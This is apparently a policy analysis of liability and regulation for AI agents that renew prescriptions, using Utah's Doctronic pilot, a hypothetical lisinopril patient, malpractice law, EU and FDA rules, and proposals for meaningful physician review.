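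A physician who reviewed only a sample made no decision about the patient, so the patient would have to show that the supervision was careless. She might show, for example, that the physician had already seen two lisinopril renewals without kidney tests and done nothing. Arguing that a 5% sample was too small would be less likely to succeed, because medicine has no settled standard for sampling an agent's work. If her renewal was in the sample and the physician missed the problem, she would also have to show that someone could have reached her in time.

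In a claim against the named prescriber, the first dispute would be over whether lending one's name to a prescription creates a duty of care. If it does, the patient could argue that no careful physician would have approved a protocol that renews lisinopril without a kidney test.

A hospital can be at fault even when its physician isn't. It might have had her kidney result on record but never given the agent access to its laboratory results, or given one physician 300 renewals to sign in an afternoon. The record system's log would show how long the physician had each renewal open. Four seconds on one renewal would count against the physician, but if every renewal that day took four seconds, that would count more against the hospital.

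She could argue against the developer that a safer design was cheap and obvious, since the agent could have refused to renew lisinopril without recent kidney and potassium results. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead over alleged defects in Character.AI's chatbot app, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts. Makers of prescription drugs and devices can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, whom the law expects to pass the warning on, but this defence makes little sense if no doctor sees the case.

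How a state divides the blame also affects what an injured patient receives. In Utah, each defendant pays only its own share. If a jury awarded her $1 million and assigned 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to her usual doctor and 20% to the physician who signed, she would lose $500,000 if the developer had gone bankrupt. Each defendant therefore has a reason to blame whoever can't pay.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

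Most malpractice claims that succeed end in a settlement, but lawyers decide what to offer partly by predicting what a jury would do. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about an invented case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. About 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist made the same mistake after reading it once without the AI and again with it.

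The same group published a larger trial of 1,334 American adults in 2025, according to AZmed's *Beyond the Algorithm*. Participants blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it. Telling them how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

An older experiment, from 2021, is closer to prescribing. Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received AI advice on a drug dose and whose patient then came to harm. Medical Xpress (2021) describes four versions, in which the AI recommended a standard or an unusual dose and the doctor followed or rejected the advice. Doctors who followed advice to give the standard dose were blamed less than those who rejected it, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations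 may be safer from malpractice liability*. But doctors who rejected an unusual dose and gave the standard one had no such protection.

These results suggest that doctors are legally safer when they agree with AI. If the physician refuses to renew the woman's lisinopril and she has a stroke, a jury will hear that the doctor overruled a correct AI. If the physician signs and she collapses, the physician can say they followed the system their employer gave them. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists are under pressure to accept the AI's answer "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He adds that patients get unnecessary tests and follow-up as a result. In prescribing, the same incentive would make physicians catch fewer of an agent's errors.

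A physician could reduce the risk by recording their own decision before seeing the agent's. This takes more time, and just over half of the jurors still found against the radiologist who read the scan twice. The experiments also simplify real trials. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, one of the 2021 researchers notes that verdicts also depend on expert testimony and on how jurors respond to what happens at trial.

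### Utah's protection for the named prescriber

Utah's agreement with Doctronic protects physicians from action by the state's licensing division but not from patients' legal claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the division promise not to take action against a physician solely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the agent. Patients keep every legal remedy they had before, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state bodies that arise from its work in the pilot. Legion's agreement also waives licensing enforcement without limiting patients' claims.

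The protection applies only if the physician "does not interact directly with a patient or other health care provider". On a plain reading, a physician could lose it by taking a worried pharmacist's call, which is an interaction with another provider, or by reviewing and approving a renewal, which is more than a nominal role. A physician who never looks at the woman's case is therefore safer from discipline than one who tries to help her. The state should instead protect physicians who carry out a defined amount of review in good faith.

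The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this waiver. The waiver also binds only Utah. Many telehealth physicians are licensed in several states, and another state's board could reach its own view.

Doctronic's terms have improved for patients since the spring. In its May memorandum, the office objected to terms that denied any doctor–patient relationship, limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees, and stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Under the late-November *Terms of Service*, the $200 limit no longer applies to renewals, and a renewal counts as the named physician's practice of medicine, whether or not that physician reviewed it. This would help the woman, because the physician could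 hardly deny that they owed her a duty of care, although a physician who had never agreed to that wording might contest it.

Other terms could still limit her claim. Where the law allows, the company's liability for renewals can't exceed the limits of the relevant insurance. If one fault injured 300 patients and the limit covered all their claims together, a $3 million policy would pay an average of $10,000 per patient. Utah also lets companies self-insure, and it is unclear what limit would apply to a company that does.

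She would also have to take her claim to a private arbitrator, unless it was small enough for a small claims court or she had opted out by letter within 30 days of registering. If she registered on the day of the renewal, she would have about nine days left to opt out after her collapse, and would probably spend them in hospital. The state's assurance that patients keep their usual remedies is accurate for its own agreement with Doctronic, but the company's terms take away her right to a jury unless she opts out in time.

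She may also have trouble getting evidence, because the agreement exempts the agent from the usual telehealth duty to create medical records and give patients access to them. Her lawyer would instead need to obtain Doctronic's decision logs.

### What a duty to supervise should require

A court can't judge a supervising physician fairly without knowing what supervision involves. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians have meaningful control only if they keep the authority to decide, are not forced to use automation, and can trace how the system reached its output, and if patients know about the system's role. For renewals, a practical duty would have five parts.

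| Requirement | In the woman's case | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The physician knows that lisinopril can raise potassium and that the agent can't see blood tests | The physician, with training from the developer |
| Information | The screen shows her latest kidney and potassium results, or warns that it has none | The hospital or practice, and the developer |
| Time | The physician can read the results before the next case | The hospital or practice |
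| Authority | The physician can stop all lisinopril renewals the same day without asking the company | The hospital or practice, and the developer |
| A workable number of cases | A limit leaves enough time for each one | The hospital or practice |

Physicians control how carefully they supervise an agent, but not how much time and information they are given to do it. A fair rule would hold the physician liable for carelessness with what they had, and the organisation liable for not providing enough time or information. The physician would still have a duty to refuse a job that made proper supervision impossible.

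Existing supervision rules often limit how many people or procedures one physician oversees. Medicare pays an anaesthetist for directing other staff only if the anaesthetist directs no more than four procedures at once, examines each patient beforehand and stays available for emergencies. Texas generally lets a physician delegate prescribing to no more than the equivalent of seven full-time nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Utah lets some medical graduates without a residency work as associate physicians. According to Powell's *Associate Physician Licensing Requirements in Utah*, the supervising physician remains responsible for all the care they give. Utah is considering a similar collaborative model for AI.

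These limits don't transfer easily to software. An associate physician might see 20 patients a day, which restricts how much the supervisor is responsible for, but one agent could renew 10,000 prescriptions a month. Allowing each physician to supervise up to four agents would achieve nothing, because a company could run its whole service as one agent, so the limit has to apply to the number of cases.

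Suppose a proper check of a renewal takes three minutes and a physician spends two hours a day on checks. That physician can review 40 renewals a day, or 800 in a month of 20 working days. A 5% sample of 10,000 monthly renewals is 500, so one physician could review the whole sample and still be the named prescriber on 9,500 prescriptions that nobody had checked. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, about ten patients a month would be at risk under that physician's name.

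Regulators would therefore need to cap both the number of reviews a physician does each day, to protect the quality of each check, and the number of prescriptions issued under one physician's name, so that the physician can realistically be responsible for them. The second cap would cost more. With a limit of 2,000 prescriptions a month, this service would need five named physicians instead of one, which would raise prices and reduce the benefit to patients who can't find a doctor. Nobody has good evidence for any particular number, so a state could start low and raise the cap for services whose physicians reliably catch planted errors.

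### Whether the signature only moves the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. In the woman's case, the developer decided what the agent could see and the hospital decided how many renewals the physician had to sign. The physician may have had only seconds to read a screen that didn't show the woman's kidney result. Omeljančiuk and colleagues share part of this concern, because clinicians bear the liability for systems they can't independently verify.

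This could also make patients less safe. If the physician's insurer pays for the injury, the developer has less reason to add a kidney check to the agent, and the physician can't add one.

But Omeljančiuk and colleagues want a clinician to remain responsible. They draw on the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who held that medicine rests on a public promise to use one's skill for the patient's good. They argue that software can't make that promise or take moral responsibility for breaking it.

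There is also a more practical argument for holding a named physician responsible. A physician who could lose their licence has a personal reason to reject an unsafe protocol before it hurts anyone, whereas a company may treat compensation as a business cost. An injured patient would also know whom to approach first, instead of having to find out which of several companies had built, configured and run the agent.

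These are good reasons to keep a professional responsible for the agent, but only one who can change how it works. A named prescriber who could remove lisinopril from the agent's list should answer for leaving it there. If the company prints a physician's name on 10,000 prescriptions but gives that physician no say over the protocol, the name makes patients feel safer without protecting them. Utah's waiver makes this worse by also removing the threat of discipline, one of the main reasons for having a named physician.

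Even a careful physician will miss some errors, as the experiments with planted errors showed. Malpractice law requires only reasonable care, so a physician who read the renewal properly and still missed the problem might owe the woman no damages.

### Other ways to compensate patients

Making the developer liable would put the cost on the party best able to fix the agent. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for the software's eye-screening results and carries malpractice insurance. Since 2019, AMA policy has called on developers of autonomous AI to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnosis. Developer liability works well for eye screening because the software either reads the photograph correctly or it doesn't. The renewal agent followed its rules correctly on the facts it had, so its developer could blame the hospital for not supplying the kidney result. A contract for such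 an agent would also have to assign responsibility for missing information.

Insurance can pay the patient regardless of who is at fault, provided the policy covers AI decisions. Utah requires companies in its pilots to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers such decisions. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that this coverage may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility, but advises clinicians to assess their own liability risk.

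Insurance also makes unsafe agents more expensive to run, but only to the extent that injured patients make claims, and most never do. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a payment of $400,000, insurance would cost at least $4 per renewal. At one in 10,000 it would cost at least $40, too much for a cheap refill service. Localio and colleagues (1991) estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries in New York hospitals led to a malpractice claim. If the same share of injuries caused by agents led to claims, the $40 would fall to less than $1, and the more dangerous agent would still be cheap to insure.

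No-fault compensation would reach more of these patients. New Zealand compensates people for injuries caused by treatment without requiring proof of negligence, and in return largely bars them from suing for damages. The United States has a narrower scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. A small levy on AI renewals could fund a similar scheme. The woman would still have to show that the renewal caused her injury, but not that the physician had been careless.

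The main objection to no-fault payment is that a company has little reason to improve if it pays the same levy whatever its record. A state could charge more to companies whose agents injure more patients, if it could reliably find those injuries. No-fault payment also wouldn't replace discipline for a physician or company that ignored a known danger.

### The EU's new product liability directive

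The European Union has settled some of the questions that remain open in the United States. Its new product liability directive, which member states must write into national law, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985. The new directive explicitly treats software, including cloud software, as a product.

Suppose the woman lived in an EU country and used an agent first supplied in 2027. She would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. Once she had presented a plausible case, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court would presume that the agent was defective if the developer refused, or if the agent didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the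 technology was so complex that proof was excessively difficult, she might only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely.

The physician's signature would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. When a defect and another person's mistake both contribute to an injury, the patient can claim full compensation from the developer, which may then seek a share from the physician or hospital under national law. A developer can't limit this liability in its contract with her, so a cap like Doctronic's would not affect her claim. The developer also remains liable for defects introduced by updates it controls.

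She could still lose, because the developer might argue that the agent wasn't defective given that patients had been clearly told it couldn't see blood tests. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer can also usually escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but that defence would be weak here because doctors have known for decades that lisinopril can raise potassium.

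The directive doesn't cover the United Kingdom, whose Consumer Protection Act of 1987 is based on the old European rules. It is still uncertain how far that Act covers software supplied on its own.

Negligence by a physician or hospital is still a matter of national law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. Patients will therefore often find it easier to claim compensation from the developer than from the physician or hospital. A hospital buying an agent should check whether its contract lets the developer recover that compensation from the hospital or its physicians, because they could then end up paying for the developer's mistakes.

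## What the law requires and what an autonomous agent would need

Liability rules apply after an agent has hurt someone, while other laws determine whether it may act at all. In the United States, states decide who may prescribe, and the FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell. An agent that renews lisinopril without a physician's approval must meet both sets of requirements, because approval under one doesn't count as approval under the other.

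### Where the law already requires a person

Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a drug like lisinopril only on a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law" to administer it, and may refill it only if the prescriber has authorised refills. Congress left licensing to the states, so a state can let nurse practitioners prescribe without a change in federal law. Utah's pilots rely on a physician to meet the prescription requirement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a physician approves every renewal, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the agent. It is unclear whether a court would treat approving a protocol as prescribing for a patient the physician has never considered.

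The federal rules for controlled drugs are more explicit. An assistant may prepare the prescription, but the practitioner must sign it personally with two factors, such as a password and a fingerprint, and may not let anyone else use them. The software must display the prescription before the practitioner signs, and one signature can cover several prescriptions only if they are for the same patient. Utah can't waive these rules. Its pilots exclude controlled drugs, and it has also removed the headache tablet containing butalbital from Doctronic's list.

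Hospitals have more flexibility over timing. Medicare's rules require a responsible practitioner to authenticate each order "promptly", but the practitioner can do this after a nurse has acted under a standing order. The rules don't mention AI agents. A hospital that let an agent start treatment under a standing order would be relying on rules written with nurses in mind.

Several states have added laws about AI itself. The table puts three of them beside the federal rules.

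| Rule | What it covers | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prescription law | Prescription drugs | Issue the prescription, as a licensed practitioner |
| Federal controlled-drug rules | Electronic prescriptions for drugs such as opioids | Sign personally, with two factors |
| Medicare hospital rules | Orders for hospital patients | Authenticate each order, sometimes after the care |
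| Texas, since September 2025 | Records that a practitioner creates with AI | Review all of them, to the medical board's standards |
| California, since January 2025 | Insurers' refusals of care as medically unnecessary | Make the decision, as a physician or other qualified clinician |
| Illinois, since August 2025 | Therapy and psychotherapy | Approve treatment plans and do all the talking with clients |

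The Texas law requires a practitioner to review every AI-made record but doesn't require the review to happen before anyone acts on the record. A doctor who read the week's notes on Friday might comply, depending on the board's standards, even if a colleague had relied on one of them on Tuesday. Texas is stricter with insurers and bars their software from making any part of a decision to refuse care.

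California's insurance law, which Hooper Lundy summarises, lets an insurer's software approve treatment by itself but requires a clinician to decide on any refusal. That is sensible because a wrongful refusal is the error most likely to hurt the patient. When an agent prescribes, a wrongful approval is usually the more dangerous error. A similar law for prescribing would therefore let the agent refer patients to a doctor by itself but require a clinician to approve each prescription, as Utah's pilots do at first.

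Another California law requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human. The label isn't required if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives clinics a reason to review messages, but also to rush the review. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. If a doctor approves a faulty draft after a cursory look, the patient receives it without the label that might have made them more careful.

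### Human oversight in European and British law

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The amount of oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so reviewing decisions afterwards could be enough for a low-risk task.

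Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to organisations that use high-risk AI systems, including hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer. These duties cover most of what a supervising physician needs, although the Act doesn't limit how many cases one person can oversee.

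Most AI that diagnoses or recommends treatment will count as high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment. The Act's duties for these products were due to apply from August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. They also postponed the date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission has also proposed taking medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements and relying mainly on device law, which could weaken Articles 14 and 26 for clinical agents before those articles apply.

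Other European laws already restrict autonomous prescribing. EU law on cross-border care defines a prescription as an order issued by a member of a regulated health profession, and each country decides which professions qualify. Data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An organisation that uses health data to make such a decision generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that allows it.

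The United Kingdom likewise reserves prescribing for named professions and requires the prescriber's signature, which can be electronic. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a sandbox where companies and regulators work out how to test difficult products. Unlike Utah's sandbox, AI Airlock doesn't let an agent take over a task that the law reserves for a clinician.

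### When software counts as a medical device

In American law, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is generally a medical device, and the FDA has to authorise many such devices before sale. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out the conditions, all of which the software must meet:

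1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Its 2022 guidance had excluded software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

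This change gives some makers of pended orders limited help. An order for 20 milligrams of lisinopril is a single recommendation, but it isn't the only appropriate option for the woman with high blood pressure, because adding a second drug would also be reasonable. The developer would face less legal risk if the screen showed both choices, with her readings and blood tests beside them. That would also make it harder for her doctor to sign without thinking.

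The revised guidance is also stricter about whether a clinician can independently review a recommendation. According to National Law Review, the FDA will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A doctor with seconds to respond to a sepsis warning can't check its basis the way a doctor adjusting a lisinopril dose can.

An agent that acts alone fits the exemption badly. It doesn't give its recommendation to a professional, as the third condition requires, and no professional reviews the basis for that recommendation before the patient is affected, as the fourth assumes. An agent that also reads a continuous glucose sensor would probably fail the first condition too. A hospital can therefore change a product's legal position by changing one setting. If the lisinopril agent only prepares orders, its developer can argue that it is exempt decision support. If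 the hospital lets the same agent send prescriptions, the developer largely loses that argument.

The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not that they actually do so. Software with excellent sources might qualify even if every doctor using it approves its recommendations within two seconds. The law treats human review as a reason for less federal testing, without any measure of how many errors the reviewers catch.

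### The FDA's position on the Utah pilots

As far as public records show, the FDA has neither authorised Doctronic's agent nor acted against it. Early in 2026 the agency declined to comment on the pilot, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In July an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. The Associated Press (2026) described the FDA's approach as hands-off.

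Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The argument has some force, since the FDA doesn't license doctors or decide how they treat patients. But a state's authority over who may prescribe doesn't settle whether the software is a device. IDx-DR also does work that a doctor would otherwise do, and its maker needed FDA authorisation. Penn LDI has published an argument that Doctronic's use meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance.

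If it does, Utah can't waive the federal requirement, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. The state's AI office says its agreements affect only state practice rules and leave the FDA's authority intact. The FDA could still require the company to seek authorisation or stop.

In practice, enforcement depends largely on the FDA, because private citizens can't sue to enforce the Act and courts rarely review the agency's decisions not to enforce it. Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026) quotes a warning that the FDA may "look the other way", leaving patients and clinicians without assurances about safety. A company that expands in reliance on the FDA's inaction also takes a risk, because a later administration could enforce the same law against a service with many thousands of patients.

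Developers can instead seek clearance for a narrow, supervised agent. The FDA cleared one from UpDoc in December 2025, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines treatment under a clinician's supervision. This seems to conflict with the statement that the FDA has authorised no chatbots, unless the agency doesn't regard UpDoc's product as one. UpDoc's case shows that a narrow, supervised agent can be cleared under the existing system, but not that an unsupervised one could be.

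### How the FDA might test an agent

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, so it changes no rules. The agency left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes. The comment period closed on 19 October.

The paper would grade each function by what it does and by the consequences of an error. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels of activity: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. An agent that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even under the same supervision. Telling patients to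 talk to their doctor wouldn't necessarily move a product to a lower level.

Testing would resemble a doctor's training. The company would first run the finished product, not just its language model, through standard tests of knowledge, safety and consistency. Innolitics reports that tests for agents could cover whether they notice when a tool fails and whether they stop for a human before an irreversible action. Sending too many or too few patients to emergency care would count against a product.

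The company would then show how the product performs in more realistic conditions. It might run the agent on past cases, or on current ones with its output hidden from staff. It could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective trial. Riskier products would need stronger evidence. For the lisinopril agent, the company could hide the output from staff and measure how often the agent would have renewed the drug despite a high potassium result, without exposing any patient to the error.

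The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises companies seeking authorisation, supports this because a trial tests one version of a product, while monitoring can catch later changes. But patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but much less so for a blood thinner, where the first sign of a problem could be a fatal bleed. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

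None of this is likely to become a formal requirement soon. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 but didn't issue key guidance until years later. The FDA's new paper also doesn't settle which AI functions are devices, the main federal question about Utah's pilots.

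### Utah's draft definition of meaningful review

On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office published draft language for a clinical AI law, which is due to go before the legislature in 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed clinician makes an "affirmative decision". A directive system follows an approved written protocol and can act before a clinician looks at the case. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses or treats patients, including by prescribing, with no meaningful review.

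Meaningful review requires a clinician to evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. Five common arrangements would not qualify:

- checking only a sample of outputs
- reviewing an output only once the patient has received it
- verifying that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in, without judging the output
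- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- giving a clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one

This definition is much better than "human in the loop" because it covers the conditions under which reviewers fail. The last item matters most, because a hospital could no longer claim meaningful review just because an overloaded doctor had signed every order. But the draft doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how many orders are "too many". Without a limit or a test of how many errors reviewers catch, hospitals and regulators would probably argue about workload only after an injury.

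Directive and autonomous systems could operate only inside the state's sandbox. That would give Doctronic's later phases a clear but temporary legal status. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and the state may extend it twice, so no pilot can run for more than three years under current limits. After that, even an agent that had performed perfectly would have to return to prior approval unless the law changed again.

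The draft might also discourage hospitals from having their own off switch, because having one could expose them to liability. For systems that act before review, it would let patients sue whoever controls the system as if that party were a healthcare provider, and this includes anyone with the practical ability to "disable" it. The legislature could fix this by stating that the power to stop a system in an emergency doesn't by itself make a hospital responsible for everything the system does.

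Hospitals would have to record which version of each tool they run, which patients it serves, who may act on its output and whom to tell when it fails. Some of this information may become harder to get. According to Nonalgorithmic, from 28 December federal rules will no longer require certified record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built or how well they perform. A Utah hospital would then have to demand those details in its contract.

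### Four routes to authorisation

An autonomous agent could get permission through device authorisation, a sandbox, a practitioner's licence, or a collaborative agreement with a supervising physician. The first two already exist. The last two would need new law in most places, because current licences and collaborative agreements are for people.

| Route | Who tests the agent | Evidence needed | Who monitors updates | Who can withdraw permission |
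|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device authorisation | The manufacturer, with FDA review | Depends on risk, up to a randomised trial | The manufacturer, with FDA review of significant changes | The FDA |
| Practitioner licence | A licensing body, perhaps with the FDA | Exams and a period of supervised practice | The licensing body, if the law requires it | The licensing body |
| Collaborative practice | The supervising physician or employer | No common standard | The physician, who may not hear of an update | The physician, or a board acting against the physician |
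| Sandbox | The company, the state and outside reviewers | Staged review of real cases | The state, using company reports and audits | The state, at any time |

**Device authorisation** is the best route for testing the product. As a national regulator, the FDA can demand the same evidence from every company, and it can agree in advance with a manufacturer on some future changes and the tests each must pass. But the FDA doesn't decide who may prescribe in Utah or how many cases a physician there can supervise. It also has less control over changes made by the supplier of the underlying language model. The discussion paper suggests that suppliers could file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite, but filing would be voluntary.

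**A licence**, as Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose, would make the agent's permitted scope explicit. The federal Healthy Technology Act would partly provide one. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that it would let AI qualify as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and was still there when Penn LDI discussed it after Utah's launch. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* suggests that the bill could displace state programmes like Utah's, although it would still require each state's authorisation.

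Bills on authorising clinical AI have also appeared in Iowa and Idaho, and two advocacy groups have written templates for other states. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would recognise autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider, with its own advisory board and sandbox. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require a super-majority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The institute wants to stop doctors from blocking competitors, which is a fair concern. But the vote requirement would make it harder for regulators to narrow an agent's powers after patients had been hurt than to widen them, and safety requires narrowing to be easier.

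The Federation of State Medical Boards wants stronger oversight and accountability for AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The federation's recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them.

Licensing suits software less well than it suits people. A company can replace an agent's model overnight, so a passed exam is a less reliable guide to how the agent will perform a month later than it is for a doctor. Suspending an agent's licence could also be more disruptive than suspending one doctor's, because every patient who uses the agent could lose access to prescription renewals on the same day. Before a licensing body could safely use suspension, its main power, it would need technical staff to track versions and a plan for those patients.

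**Collaborative practice** keeps a physician close to the patients and could start with familiar drugs such as lisinopril. Its main weakness is testing. Physicians have no practical way to test a new model version, and if 50 of them supervised the same agent, each might see one serious error and never learn of the other 49. This route would work only if another body tested the agent and pooled the physicians' reports.

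**Sandboxes** can produce evidence that no other route has yet produced, because they let regulators watch an agent treat real patients under close review. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes a process that includes outside clinical reviewers and a trial version that the state tries to break. For Nolla's acne service, two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first. The company can apply to move to later review only if physicians agree with the agent at least 95% of the time and the agent never misses a condition that should have stopped it.

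The main weakness is the evidence the state accepts before launch. Bressman said in an Associated Press report, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that Utah should have demanded data on refills before Doctronic's launch and that officials were mostly taking the company's word. Utah has since decided to also send new proposals to independent evaluators. Because the office that runs the sandbox also has a duty to foster innovation, these evaluators should publish their findings instead of reporting only to the state.

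Utah is already thinking about what could follow its sandbox. The State of Utah has presented its medical board with four long-term models, which it calls hypotheses:

- **Collaborative practice:** AI works under a physician's oversight.
- **Physician licensure:** The FDA evaluates the agent's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division enforces the rules afterwards.
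- **Clinical trial framework:** Permission depends on evidence from structured, monitored trials.
- **AI lifecycle management:** Regulators track harm, bias and changes in performance for as long as the agent is in use.

These models complement each other more than they compete. A trial can show whether an agent is safe enough to start using, and lifecycle monitoring can show whether later versions are still safe, but neither can show both. The licensure model is the most complete because it assigns product testing to the FDA and supervision to the states, which matches what each already does. Two approvals would slow companies down, and a small state may struggle to run a digital residency. States could reduce that burden by recognising each other's results, as many already do with nurses' licences.

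### What a rule would have to settle

Whichever route a state chooses, the rule has to specify what the agent may do. Permission to "manage blood pressure" is too vague to test or enforce. A usable rule would let the agent raise lisinopril from 10 to 20 milligrams in adults who aren't pregnant, have kidney and potassium results from the past three months, and have a repeat test booked. The rule should also prohibit workarounds, such as messaging patients to take two tablets.

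The agent then needs a limit on errors. Federal officials favour comparing AI with existing care. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the Medicare agency's November roadmap for clinical AI proposes a "better than today" standard. That is fairer than demanding perfection, but it is hard to show that an agent meets the standard for rare harms. If 0.5% of ordinary renewals and 0.4% of the agent's contained a serious error, a trial would need about 70,000 renewals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Regulators will usually have to set an absolute limit for dangerous errors and test the agent with planted cases, then use the comparison with ordinary care for more common outcomes such as blood pressure control.

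The review rate should initially be set as a number of cases as well as a percentage. By the rule of three, even reviewers who recognised every error would need to check about 1,500 cases and find no serious errors to be confident that fewer than 1 in 500 were seriously wrong. A 10% sample of 15,000 renewals provides that many cases, but a service that handles 500 renewals would review only 50. Small services would therefore need to review every case for longer, while large ones could review a smaller share if they checked enough cases for each group of drugs.

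Somebody must also have the authority to stop the agent without the company's agreement. Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but its officials won't be monitoring the agent around the clock. The rule should therefore give a named clinician at each site the power to stop the agent in an emergency. It should also let pharmacists refuse or escalate individual prescriptions, as Utah's pilots already do.

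Incident reporting works best when it triggers action. In Utah's newer pilots, companies must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians must then resume reviewing every prescription before it is issued. Medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA, or five working days if urgent action is needed. Returning to physician review requires enough physicians on standby. A service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a month would need about 13 physicians, each reviewing for two hours a day at three minutes a case, and with only one, patients' renewals would be delayed.

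Reports should include near misses, such as a pharmacist catching a wrong dose, because they are more common than injuries and can reveal a fault sooner. Another State of Utah presentation lists the lack of any standard for reporting near misses as one of the gaps in current regulation.

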